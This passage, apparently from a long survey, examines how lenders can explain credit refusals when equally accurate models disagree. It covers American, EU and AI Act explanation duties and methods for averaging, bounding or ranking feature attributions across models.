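$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

If all five lenders buy their rule from a supplier that rolled the die once, the chance is only 33 percent. Each lender's explanation would be equally accurate in both situations.

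Black, Raghavan and Barocas disagree that isolated arbitrariness is harmless. They read American credit law as protecting people from careless decisions by any one lender, even if they could borrow elsewhere. To suggest how much may be at stake, they cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. Black, Raghavan and Barocas think that, if the bureaus have similar data and aims, much of the gap probably comes from equally accurate models giving different predictions.

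They also distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from random ones, which somebody deliberately left to chance. A developer who keeps the first model that performs well, unaware that others would do as well, chooses arbitrarily. The lender with the die chooses randomly, and can explain why if it has thought about the alternatives.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas want lenders to go further and write a "meta-rule", a list of requirements a model must meet besides accuracy, with a justification for each. The lender considers only models that meet the list. If several remain, it can pick one at random or combine them, and it records why. A meta-rule might require that most applicants can improve their score within a year. If that requirement excluded $2I$, the die would decide only between $2S$ and $I + S$, and the lender could tell anyone who asked why it didn't use $2I$.

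Some people would still lose out under any meta-rule. An applicant with average income and very low savings would do better under $2I$. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to have a lender pick one model over an equally accurate alternative. They accept this, but add that nobody has to receive a particular prediction for the sake of accuracy. The applicant can therefore reasonably ask why the lender chose its model, even without a right to a different choice.

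### Conflicting models as grounds for contesting a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that people with features $x$ will repay, and let $\tau$ be the lender's threshold. The epistemically correct decision $d(x)$ is to lend if $p(x) > \tau$ and refuse otherwise. The actual decision $\hat d(x)$ may differ, because the lender has only a model's estimate of $p(x)$.

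They argue that standard explanations don't show that a decision was incorrect in this sense, even when they reveal something odd. One of their decision trees, trained on German Credit, refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. A larger loan shouldn't improve anyone's chances, so the model is probably wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the acceptance at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

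Equally good models that disagree about the decision are better evidence. Suppose the lender draws its model at random from those that its selection process could have produced, and the applicant's file contains no errors. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

$$P\bigl(\hat d(x) \neq d(x)\bigr) \ge \min\bigl\{P(\hat d(x) = 1),\; P(\hat d(x) = 0)\bigr\}$$

where 1 means a loan and 0 a refusal. The proof considers the two possible correct decisions. Say 30 percent of the models would accept the applicant and 70 percent would refuse. If the correct decision is to refuse, 30 percent of the models are wrong. If it is to accept, 70 percent are wrong. At least 30 percent are therefore wrong either way. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders estimate this figure from a random sample of models and report it to the applicant. The estimate tends to be slightly too low in small samples.

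The theorem gives the chance of a wrong decision before the lender draws its model. It doesn't give the chance that a particular refusal was wrong. In the loan example the expected repayment is $I + S$, which can take the place of $p(x)$, with −1.5 as the threshold. Here are two applicants whom the lender refused under $2I$:

| Income and savings | Rules that refuse | Correct decision | Chance of a wrong decision before the roll | Refusal under $2I$ |
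|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -0.6)$ | $2I$ and $I + S$ | Refuse | 1/3 | Correct |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $2I$ only | Accept | 1/3 | Wrong |

A lender that followed the recommendation would report one third to both applicants, although by its own standard the lender has treated only one of them wrongly. Knowing how many models agreed with the refusal would help them more. The applicant at $(-1, 0)$ could then point out that most of the lender's good models would have granted the loan. That would not prove the refusal was wrong, since the majority can be mistaken.

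The theorem also concerns conflicting decisions, not conflicting reasons. All three rules refuse the applicant at $(-1, -1)$, so the lower bound is zero even though their explanations differ. Under this theorem, conflicting explanations are therefore not evidence that the refusal was a mistake. A bound of zero does not prove that the refusal was correct either, because every model could be wrong.

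Freiesleben and colleagues accept two other grounds for reversing a decision: errors in the applicant's file, and relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. A faithful explanation can help with the first. Suppose the applicant at $(-1, -0.6)$ really has an income of −0.7. Correcting the record raises the score under $2I$ to −1.4, so the lender has to grant the loan or admit that it doesn't trust its own rule. Correcting an error in the savings record would have made no difference. An applicant who knows that the deployed rule used only income knows which record to check, even if the lender chose that rule by rolling a die.

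## What the law accepts as the reasons for a decision

An American lender that uses the rule $2I$ can lawfully give "income" as its reason for refusing a loan, even if it could have used an equally accurate rule based on savings. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with an official commentary.

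Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses a consumer loan, it must either state its reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The statement of reasons must be specific and give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant missed the passing score or didn't meet its internal standards.

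### Factors the lender actually used

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender states must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and a lender that uses a credit score can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the decision. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. When a lender uses both a computer score and a loan officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

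These rules concern what produced the refusal, not whether it was justified, so the existence of other good models doesn't change which reasons the lender must give. A lender that uses $2I$ can't cite savings, even though savings predict repayment as well as income does. The rules also exclude methods such as conditional Shapley values, which can attribute part of a decision to a factor the lender never scored. Passing on a language model's rationale is also risky, because it can omit factors that affected the decision.

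The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can easily interpret that reason, but "number of credit lines" would leave them unsure whether to open an account or close one.

### Two permitted comparisons

The commentary describes two methods for selecting the principal reasons, but doesn't require any particular method. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

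Suppose a lender's scorecard adds up points for three factors, and an applicant gets 40, 30 and 20.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| Credit use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Length of record | 20 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

The main reason is credit use under the first method and payment history under the second. Neither method is wrong. They differ because, in this example, people who barely pass have much weaker payment histories than the average applicant and make up for it with better credit use. The two methods are the same feature attribution with different baselines. For a scorecard that only adds up points, each factor's shortfall from the average of all applicants is its Shapley value with the sign reversed.

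The first method doesn't always give an applicant more useful advice, even though it compares them with people who only just got a loan. Suppose the pass mark is 115 and the applicant has 90 points, so they need 25 more. Raising their points for credit use to the average near the pass mark would add only 20, so the lender would still refuse. Raising their points for payment history to the average of all applicants would add exactly 25. With other numbers, the first method could give the better advice. Regulation B doesn't require that correcting the stated reason would be enough to get the loan.

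Listing several reasons reduces the conflict. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In this example, the lender could list all three factors. If there were 20 factors, the two methods could still produce different lists of four.

The commentary does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason. But a lender that uses the first method and gives only one reason leaves out payment history, which is the main reason under the second method. These provisions seem compatible only if the method used determines which factors count as "principal." On that reading, Regulation B assumes there is a true answer about which factors the lender scored, but not a single true answer about which mattered most.

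Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. Both comparisons need separate points for each factor, which a neural network doesn't produce. A lender could use SHAP with past applicants as the baseline, which is the closest counterpart to the second comparison, but SHAP can rank a different feature first when rerun. The commentary lets lenders choose between comparisons, but that doesn't excuse errors in calculating the one they choose. If another run would have given a different main reason, the lender may struggle to show that its letter is accurate.

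American law can require a lender to give two lists of reasons for one refusal. If the lender relied on a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, and these can differ from the factors behind the score without either list being wrong.

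### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct guidance on algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that using a complex model doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned against relying on the checklist in the regulation's sample letters when the real reason isn't on it. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and they were still on that list in June 2026.

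The withdrawal covered 67 documents. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, notes that the CFPB cited a general policy against issuing guidance and didn't question what the documents said. Regulation B and its commentary still apply. The Federal Reserve's parallel text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also still says that ticking the nearest box on a sample letter isn't enough if the lender used a different factor. A lender that uses a neural network therefore has the same duties as before, but less official guidance on how to meet them.

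### The procedure actually applied

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, rather than a right to the principal reasons. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the quoted phrase in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), often called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

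A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given the customer meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. So sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

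The words "actually applied" again refer to the deployed model. An explanation drawn from a different but equally accurate model would be false, even if that model had given the customer the same score. But the judgment doesn't require a single main reason, and the kind of explanation the court suggested can have several correct versions. The applicant in the points example would have passed with 25 more points for payment history, or with 25 more for credit use if the scorecard allows that many. Both statements are true, and a lender could mention only one.

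The court requires an explanation because people need one to express their point of view and contest the decision. This favours an explanation that helps the applicant find mistakes. An applicant can check a statement such as "Payment history counted for 40 points, and we recorded three late payments", but may not be able to check a list of Shapley values.

### The AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and it covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

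The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR provision concerns automated decisions, so this right may matter most when a loan officer uses a score but makes the final decision.

A true account of the system's role must describe the system the organisation used, so other good models are again irrelevant. "Main elements" is vaguer than anything in Regulation B. Article 86 doesn't specify how to identify these elements or whether they must include the factors with the largest effect on the score. In the points example, it gives no basis for preferring credit use to payment history.

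It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendments left the AI Act's general date of application at 2 August 2026. The amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpone the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't among the postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since August.

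Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that the right to an explanation has no effect until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed specific sections and did not include Article 86.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that deploys its model before December 2027 might therefore avoid Article 86 for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

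### Where other good models might matter

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues argue that a different part of the AI Act makes equally accurate models relevant. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to report performance for "specific persons". The researchers argue that if equally accurate models give someone conflicting decisions, none of the models is reliable for that person, however accurate it is overall. They want providers to train comparable models, measure how much the models disagree about each case, and make the results available to the organisations that use the system.

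This is a reasonable use of predictive multiplicity, but the legal argument is less certain. The Act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider writes its documentation before most applicants apply, so the phrase could mean kinds of people rather than each individual. These duties are also among those postponed to December 2027.

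Freiesleben and colleagues similarly argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to contest a decision, including evidence that equally good models disagree. The CJEU's wording doesn't obviously support this, because it is hard to describe a model the lender never used as part of the procedure "actually applied". Their case would be stronger if the lender had trained several models and chosen between them, because that choice would arguably be part of the procedure.

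Both proposals concern conflicting decisions, so neither would help an applicant whom every good model refuses for a different reason.

### Who chooses the reason

Since none of these texts prescribes a single method, the lender has some freedom to choose the reason it gives. In the points example, it can name either credit use or payment history, depending on which comparison it chooses. It can also decide how far above the pass mark counts as "slightly above". The way it divides the factors also affects their ranking. If the scorecard splits payment history into three items with shortfalls of 9, 8 and 8 from the average of all applicants, credit use and length of record, at 10 each, rank above all three.

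Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in 2020 that this kind of freedom gives decision-makers unchecked power. They were writing about principal reasons and about explanations that tell people what would have changed the outcome. Both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, so someone has to choose which ones to highlight. The points on a scorecard don't settle which features are most useful for an applicant to know about, because an applicant might gain ten points for credit use by paying down a card for a month but need years to gain ten for length of record.

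Sebastian Bordt and colleagues went further in 2022, arguing that explanations computed after a decision can't achieve the law's aims when the lender and the applicant have opposing interests. Because several explanations are usually defensible, the lender can pick the one that suits it, and the applicant can't show that it is wrong. The points example supports this argument, since even a simple scorecard can produce two different main reasons that are both lawful. But the lender can't cite a factor that it didn't score, and a regulator with access to the model can check this.

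Several safeguards would narrow the choice further:

- **Fix the method in advance.** The lender would record its comparison group, its division into factors and its calculation settings before it sees any applications, and use them for everyone. It could still choose a method that generally makes it look good, but couldn't switch methods to hide an awkward reason in one case.
- **State the comparison.** The letter could read "compared with applicants who only just passed, you lost most points on credit use".
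- **Keep what is needed to check the answer.** This means the deployed model, the comparison data and any random seed. A regulator could then repeat the calculation and try the other comparison. A lender might object that its model is a trade secret, but the CJEU held in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

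A regulator could also prescribe one comparison for all lenders. Applicants could then compare letters from different lenders more easily, and no lender could choose the comparison that suited it. But the regulator would have to decide what the letter should tell applicants. A comparison with the average near the pass mark shows how an applicant differs from people who narrowly got a loan, while a comparison with the average of all applicants shows where their record is unusually weak.

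## Reporting agreement, averages and ranges instead of one explanation

A lender that can get several explanations of one refusal doesn't have to pick one. It can report an average, a range, or only the points on which the explanations agree. What such a summary means depends on what the lender has combined:

| What the lender combines | What it reports | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
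| Reruns of one method | An estimate with an interval | How precisely has the tool estimated its number for this model? |
| Different methods | A weighted mix | Which numbers do best on a chosen test of quality? |
| Equally accurate models | An average | What would the average of these models attribute to each feature? |
| Equally accurate models | A range | How much, and how little, could a good model attribute to this feature? |
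| Equally accurate models | A partial order | On which comparisons between features do all good models agree? |

A lender can also change the model itself, so that there is less conflict to report.

### Intervals for reruns

Dylan Slack and colleagues designed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to show how uncertain a sampled explanation is (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, 2020). BayesLIME replaces LIME's ordinary linear fit with a Bayesian regression, which returns a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), which compares such tools, takes the mean of that distribution as the attribution and a 95 percent credible interval as the uncertainty.

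The researchers tested the method on a function whose true attributions they knew, and estimates with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the truth. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were also faster than an earlier approach, taking 20.3 and 21.1 seconds to explain one image classification, compared with 139.2.

Reporting intervals can stop a lender from naming a main reason without a basis for it. Debt and loan size have equal attributions in the loan model $x_1x_2^2$, but a tool that draws ten random orders might report 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for loan size. The 95 percent intervals would be roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for debt and 0.1 to 0.7 for loan size, which are too imprecise to rank the two.

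But the interval covers only the error in estimating the chosen quantity. With debt fixed at 1, LIME's coefficient for loan size is close to 2 in a narrow neighbourhood and 1 in a wide one. With enough random points, a lender could get a tight interval around either number, and the two intervals wouldn't overlap.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how the rankings vary. They point out that a standard deviation alone doesn't show whether the variation matters, because a small change in the numbers can reorder the features. For each person, they identified the feature with the largest average attribution over five runs. With FT-Transformer and random background samples, that feature came first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs on German Credit and the diabetes data, but in only 70.2 percent on Give Me Some Credit. A letter could say "debt came first in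 four of five runs". However, five runs take five times as much computing as one and still give only a rough estimate of the frequency.

### Mixing methods

Averaging across methods is harder to justify, because the methods often measure different things. Suppose a lender explains the refusal in the same loan model with the gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion. If the lender scales each method's two attributions to add up to 1 and averages the results across methods, debt gets 42 percent and loan size 58 percent. Adding a fifth method that closely resembles the gradient changes this to 40 percent for debt and 60 percent for loan size, even though the model and the applicant are the same. It is therefore hard to say what either split measures.

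Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights by optimisation instead. The user picks a measure of quality, and the program finds the weighted mix of attributions that does best on it. One measure is infidelity, the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how much the score falls after a change to the input.

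Suppose the test sets debt, loan size or both to zero, each a third of the time. The loan score falls by 1 in all three cases, so an attribution of $(a,b)$ has an infidelity of

$$\tfrac13\left[(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2+(a+b-1)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. Without any scaling, the results are:

| Explanation | Debt | Loan size | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
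| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| One third occlusion, two thirds Shapley values | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.11 |

The mix has a lower error than any of the four methods, and no other pair of numbers would have a lower one. Decker and colleagues prove that a mix's error is never higher than the weighted average of its members' errors, which is 0.22 here, and that the improvement grows with the differences between the members. When the program estimates the best weights from $m$ random changes, the possible shortfall from the true optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

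This partly answers the objection that a mix has no meaning. The numbers $(2/3,2/3)$ are the best single pair for predicting what happens when debt, loan size or both disappear. But they no longer add up to the score, and the lender now has to choose a test instead of a method, because a different test would give a different best pair. If the test made only tiny changes to the input, the gradient alone would be best, and loan size would count twice as much as debt.

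Some tests are also poor guides to whether an explanation is true. Decker and colleagues measured how much attribution maps changed after small random changes to an image. For ResNet-18, the average change was 0.529 for a plain average of the methods and 0.410 for a mix optimised for stability. The most stable single method, with an average change of 0.483, was guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues found to be largely insensitive to what a network has learned. Optimising a mix only for stability may therefore favour methods that reveal little about the model. Optimising for infidelity instead made the maps less stable than a plain average on four of the five networks.

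An older rule divides each feature's average attribution by its standard deviation across methods, which lowers the scores of features the methods disagree on. This seems unwise because methods can disagree about a feature when it interacts with others, and such a feature may be very important.

### Averages over good models

In the repayment example, the rules $2I$, $2S$ and $I+S$ give the applicant with income and savings of −1 the attributions $(-2,0)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Their average is $(-1,-1)$.

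Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, propose reporting each feature's average attribution across models together with its variance. On the Adult income data, the average variance of exact Shapley values was 0.39 for cases where the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly, and 0.07 for the others. Using more than 60 models barely improved the variance estimates.

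The average depends on which models go into it. If the lender's training program returned $2I$ twice and each of the other rules once, the average would be $(-1.25,-0.75)$, and income would look like the main reason. Shaikhina and colleagues allow models to be weighted by likelihood or accuracy, but the conflict arises because the models are almost equally accurate, so weighting by accuracy would change the average little.

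In response to their impossibility theorem, Caraker and colleagues recommend a procedure called DASH, which also averages over models trained with different seeds. DASH averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset, so it measures overall importance and doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against a particular applicant.

Their formula for the number of models is useful more generally. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap in importance between two features, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. The average of $M$ models has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If the gap is normally distributed, keeping the chance of the wrong order to 5 percent requires the true gap to be at least 1.645 standard errors, so

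$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A gap half as large as its standard deviation requires 11 models. For the two measures of tumour size whose order was almost random, the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ was only about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. If the features are exactly tied, no number of models is enough.

In simulated data, using 25 models instead of one reduced how often pairs of correlated features changed order, from 16–19 percent of the time to 3–4 percent. The rate given in the paper's summary, less than 1 percent with 25 models, is too optimistic. The two tumour measures still changed order 29.8 percent of the time with 25 models.

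To save computing, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and going up to 10 or 25 only if some pairs remain unclear. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average. Pairs that remain unclear count as tied. Without this rule, the lender would print an arbitrary order, because two averages are almost never exactly equal.

With neural networks, the way the lender builds its group of models can also make explanations more consistent. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports improvements of up to fivefold over a simple ensemble with the same number of pre-trained networks.

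### Does the average describe any model?

The main objection to an average is that it may not describe any model the lender uses. If the lender refused the applicant under $2I$, savings had no effect on the score, but an explanation of $(-1,-1)$ would lead the applicant to check their savings record. That explanation would also cite a factor the lender never scored, which Regulation B doesn't allow.

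There is a good reply if the lender is willing to change what it deploys. Shaikhina and colleagues prove that for Shapley values

$$\phi_i\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\right)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m)$$

The left side is the explanation of a single model whose score is the average of $M$ models' scores, and the right side is the average of the $M$ separate explanations. They are equal because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of scores, and averaging before or after summing gives the same result. In ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks, the two sides matched to five decimal places. The gradient and integrated gradients have the same property if the baseline stays the same.

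The three repayment rules average to $I+S$. If the lender deploys that average, $(-1,-1)$ is an exact explanation of the refusal. In this example, the average is also the most accurate of the three rules. Averaging usually takes more computing, since each application has to go through every model in the ensemble. Linear rules need no extra computing, because their average is another linear rule.

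The equality can fail if the lender averages anything other than the attributions. Suppose the attribution for age is +1 in one model and −1 in another. It is 0 in the averaged model, but the average absolute attribution is 1. DASH uses absolute values, so its results may not match feature importance in the averaged model. Caraker and colleagues present it as a way to explain models without changing the one in use. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) note that many importance measures are nonlinear in this way, and argue for combining the models before explaining them.

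The equality also does not hold when the models vote. If three models give scores of −1.6, −1.6 and 0 and the threshold is −1.5, a majority vote refuses the applicant, but the average score of about −1.07 would lead to a loan. An average of the three explanations would describe that approval, not the refusal the applicant received.

### Ranges and partial orders

Reporting a range shows that the explanations conflict. Across the three rules, the attribution to income ranges from −2 to 0, as does the attribution to savings. A lender could report that income had no effect in one good model and accounted for the whole shortfall in another.

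Reporting a separate range for each feature can hide agreement between models, though. Suppose the attributions to income in five models are −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, and the corresponding attributions to savings are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the attribution to income is larger in size in every model.

Laberge and colleagues therefore look for agreement on each comparison directly. They first keep only features whose attributions have the same sign in every good model. They then rank feature $i$ no higher than feature $j$ only if

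$$|\phi_i(h)| \le |\phi_j(h)| \quad \text{for every model } h \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$$

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided.

They illustrate it with five neural networks trained on 1,000 simulated cases. The outcome is

$$-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5x_3$$

plus a little noise. A fourth feature, $x_4$, has no effect. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes neither the formula nor the distribution of the features, and the case to be explained has the same value, $\pi/2$, for all four features. A good account of how the outcome arises should therefore treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally.

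The networks were all accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. Four of them gave $x_2$ a larger SHAP value than $x_1$, and one did the opposite. Two ways of averaging gave these results, where a higher average rank means more important:

| Feature | Average SHAP value | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | 2.8 |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | 2.2 |
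| $x_3$ | 2.23 | 1.0 |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | 0.0 |

Both put $x_2$ above $x_1$, although the two are known to be symmetric. On a standard measure of agreement between the rankings, $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored a high 0.87 out of 1 because only one of the five networks ranked them differently, but that network was the second most accurate. The partial order puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, leaves them unranked against each other, and drops $x_4$ because its sign differed between networks.

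The average SHAP values exactly describe the averaged network, which had a typical error of 0.42 and was more accurate than any of the five individual networks. If someone deployed the averaged network, $x_2$ would contribute more than $x_1$ to its output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ matters more to the outcome itself.

The partial order ranks fewer pairs of features than the averages do, but Laberge and colleagues prove that any ranking in it also appears in the rankings from both kinds of averaging, as long as the averaged models are all within the tolerance. If every model gives one feature at least as large an attribution as another, with consistent signs, averaging can't reverse their order.

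Reporting agreement has another advantage for a refused applicant. Unlike an average, a statement that holds for every good model is guaranteed to hold for the deployed model, if that model is one of them and the lender uses the same attribution method.

But the partial order can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. It doesn't rank income against savings, because the rules $2I$, $2S$ and $I+S$ differ on which feature matters more. Laberge and colleagues' sign test is stricter and would drop both features, since each has an attribution of zero under one rule. If the lender used $2I$, a letter based on that test would omit income, the only feature that affected the decision. A partial order can supplement an explanation of the deployed model, but it can't safely replace one.

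One remedy is to report correlated features as a group. Under all three rules, income and savings together lowered the applicant's score by 2, and every other linear rule within a tolerance of 0.1 in mean squared error gives a similar total.

Narrowing the tolerance would also increase agreement. At 0.05, $2I$ and $2S$ drop out of the set, and the attribution to income lies between about −1.7 and −0.3. Both features count against the applicant under every remaining rule, but which one counts more still varies from rule to rule.

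Laberge and colleagues choose the tolerance by plotting how many statements hold across all the good models as it grows, and stopping near a bend in the curve. In their house-price example, they allowed an extra error of \$200 on houses worth between \$50,000 and \$500,000. In all the good models, the cheapest house's poor overall quality and very small first floor were then the most important reasons for its low price. This is a sensible way to explore data, but a lender shouldn't choose the tolerance based on how many statements it leaves, because a narrow enough tolerance can make almost any explanation look unanimous.

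Using too few models has the same effect. If each good model has a 10 percent chance of reversing the usual order of two features, five models will all give the usual order 59 percent of the time, but 25 models will do so only 7 percent of the time. Laberge and colleagues avoid this for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests by covering the whole Rashomon set. For neural networks, they had only the sample of five.

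### Changing the model

Black and colleagues designed selective ensembles, which combine several models trained with different random seeds. The ensemble gives the models' most common answer only if a statistical test finds that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. At a 5 percent significance level, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25 percent. An ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for one side, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15.

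Each case then has at most a 5 percent chance of getting an answer that differs from the one most such models would give. In the experiments, ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted each other on any test case. Ensembles of 20 models abstained on 1.4 to 3.6 percent of cases in six datasets, but on 16.5 percent in German Credit. They were correct on about 80 percent of the German Credit applicants they decided, compared with 74.7 percent for an ordinary ensemble that decided every case.

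Suppose two thirds of a lender's models would refuse the applicant with an income of −1 and savings of −0.6. An ensemble of 20 models would abstain about 70 percent of the time, and the application could then go to a loan officer. All the models refuse the applicant at $(-1,-1)$, so an ensemble would not abstain there, even if the models' reasons conflict. Averaging the models' attributions helps with such conflicts. Black and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on their main measures, and that abstaining increased it noticeably further only where the ensembles often abstained.

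Another option is to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that rewards a high correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that those two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. It also rose from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training hadn't targeted. On another dataset, the added term reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

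Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether agreement had improved because the explanations had become uninformative. They added random features that could not help with the predictions. LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 11.8 percent of cases with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with the new training. The new models were closer to linear, which fits the earlier finding that several methods give the same answer when features don't interact. But making networks more linear by penalising large weights hardly improved agreement, so linearity can't fully account for the improvement.

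This training addresses only disagreement between methods. In the repayment example, several methods already agree about each rule, but the reasons still change when the lender switches from $2I$ to $2S$.

Haghighat and colleagues combine good models and then replace them with one that people can read. Their main procedure finds the two models that disagree most and selects past cases where one scores higher than the other. It moves the predictions of whichever model did worse on those cases towards the known outcomes and the average of all the models, then repeats. This often removes nearly all disagreement between the models' predictions. The lender can then train a simple model to imitate the result. Applicants can read the actual rule if the lender deploys this simple model. If the lender keeps the ensemble, the simple model is only an approximate explanation.

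### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement means different things depending on what the lender varied. If reruns agree, sampling error is probably small. If methods agree, the model may have few interactions near the applicant. If models agree, the data and the developer's choices largely determine the explanation. None of these kinds of agreement would reveal an error in the past cases that affects every model.

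A lender can also produce misleading agreement by changing the data. An optional step in Haghighat and colleagues' procedure reverses the recorded outcomes of past cases that contradict a confident average prediction of the good models, then retrains. This makes sense if the outcomes were recorded wrongly. But if a borrower repaid when the models confidently predicted default, the step replaces a correct record with a false one that supports the models. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the training data with K-means made repeated runs of SHAP agree but moved their results away from the result for the full data.

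Choosing the explanation that experts find plausible isn't a good substitute for reporting how much the explanations agree. Shaikhina and colleagues describe an anonymised car insurance case in which a data scientist found that some models associated a few past accidents with a lower risk of a claim. The data scientist and a domain expert thought this made no sense, so they chose an equally accurate model that didn't use driving history. This model classified a larger share of new customers as low-risk once it was in use, and the company withdrew it, fearing that it was missing risky ones. The team never confirmed this, because the outcomes would have taken months to arrive.

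### How people respond

There is little evidence on how applicants would understand a range or a partial order. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Participants who saw a range of values relied on the model significantly more than those who saw no explanation, but those who saw a single value did not. The increase in reliance is an improvement only when the model is right, and it disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

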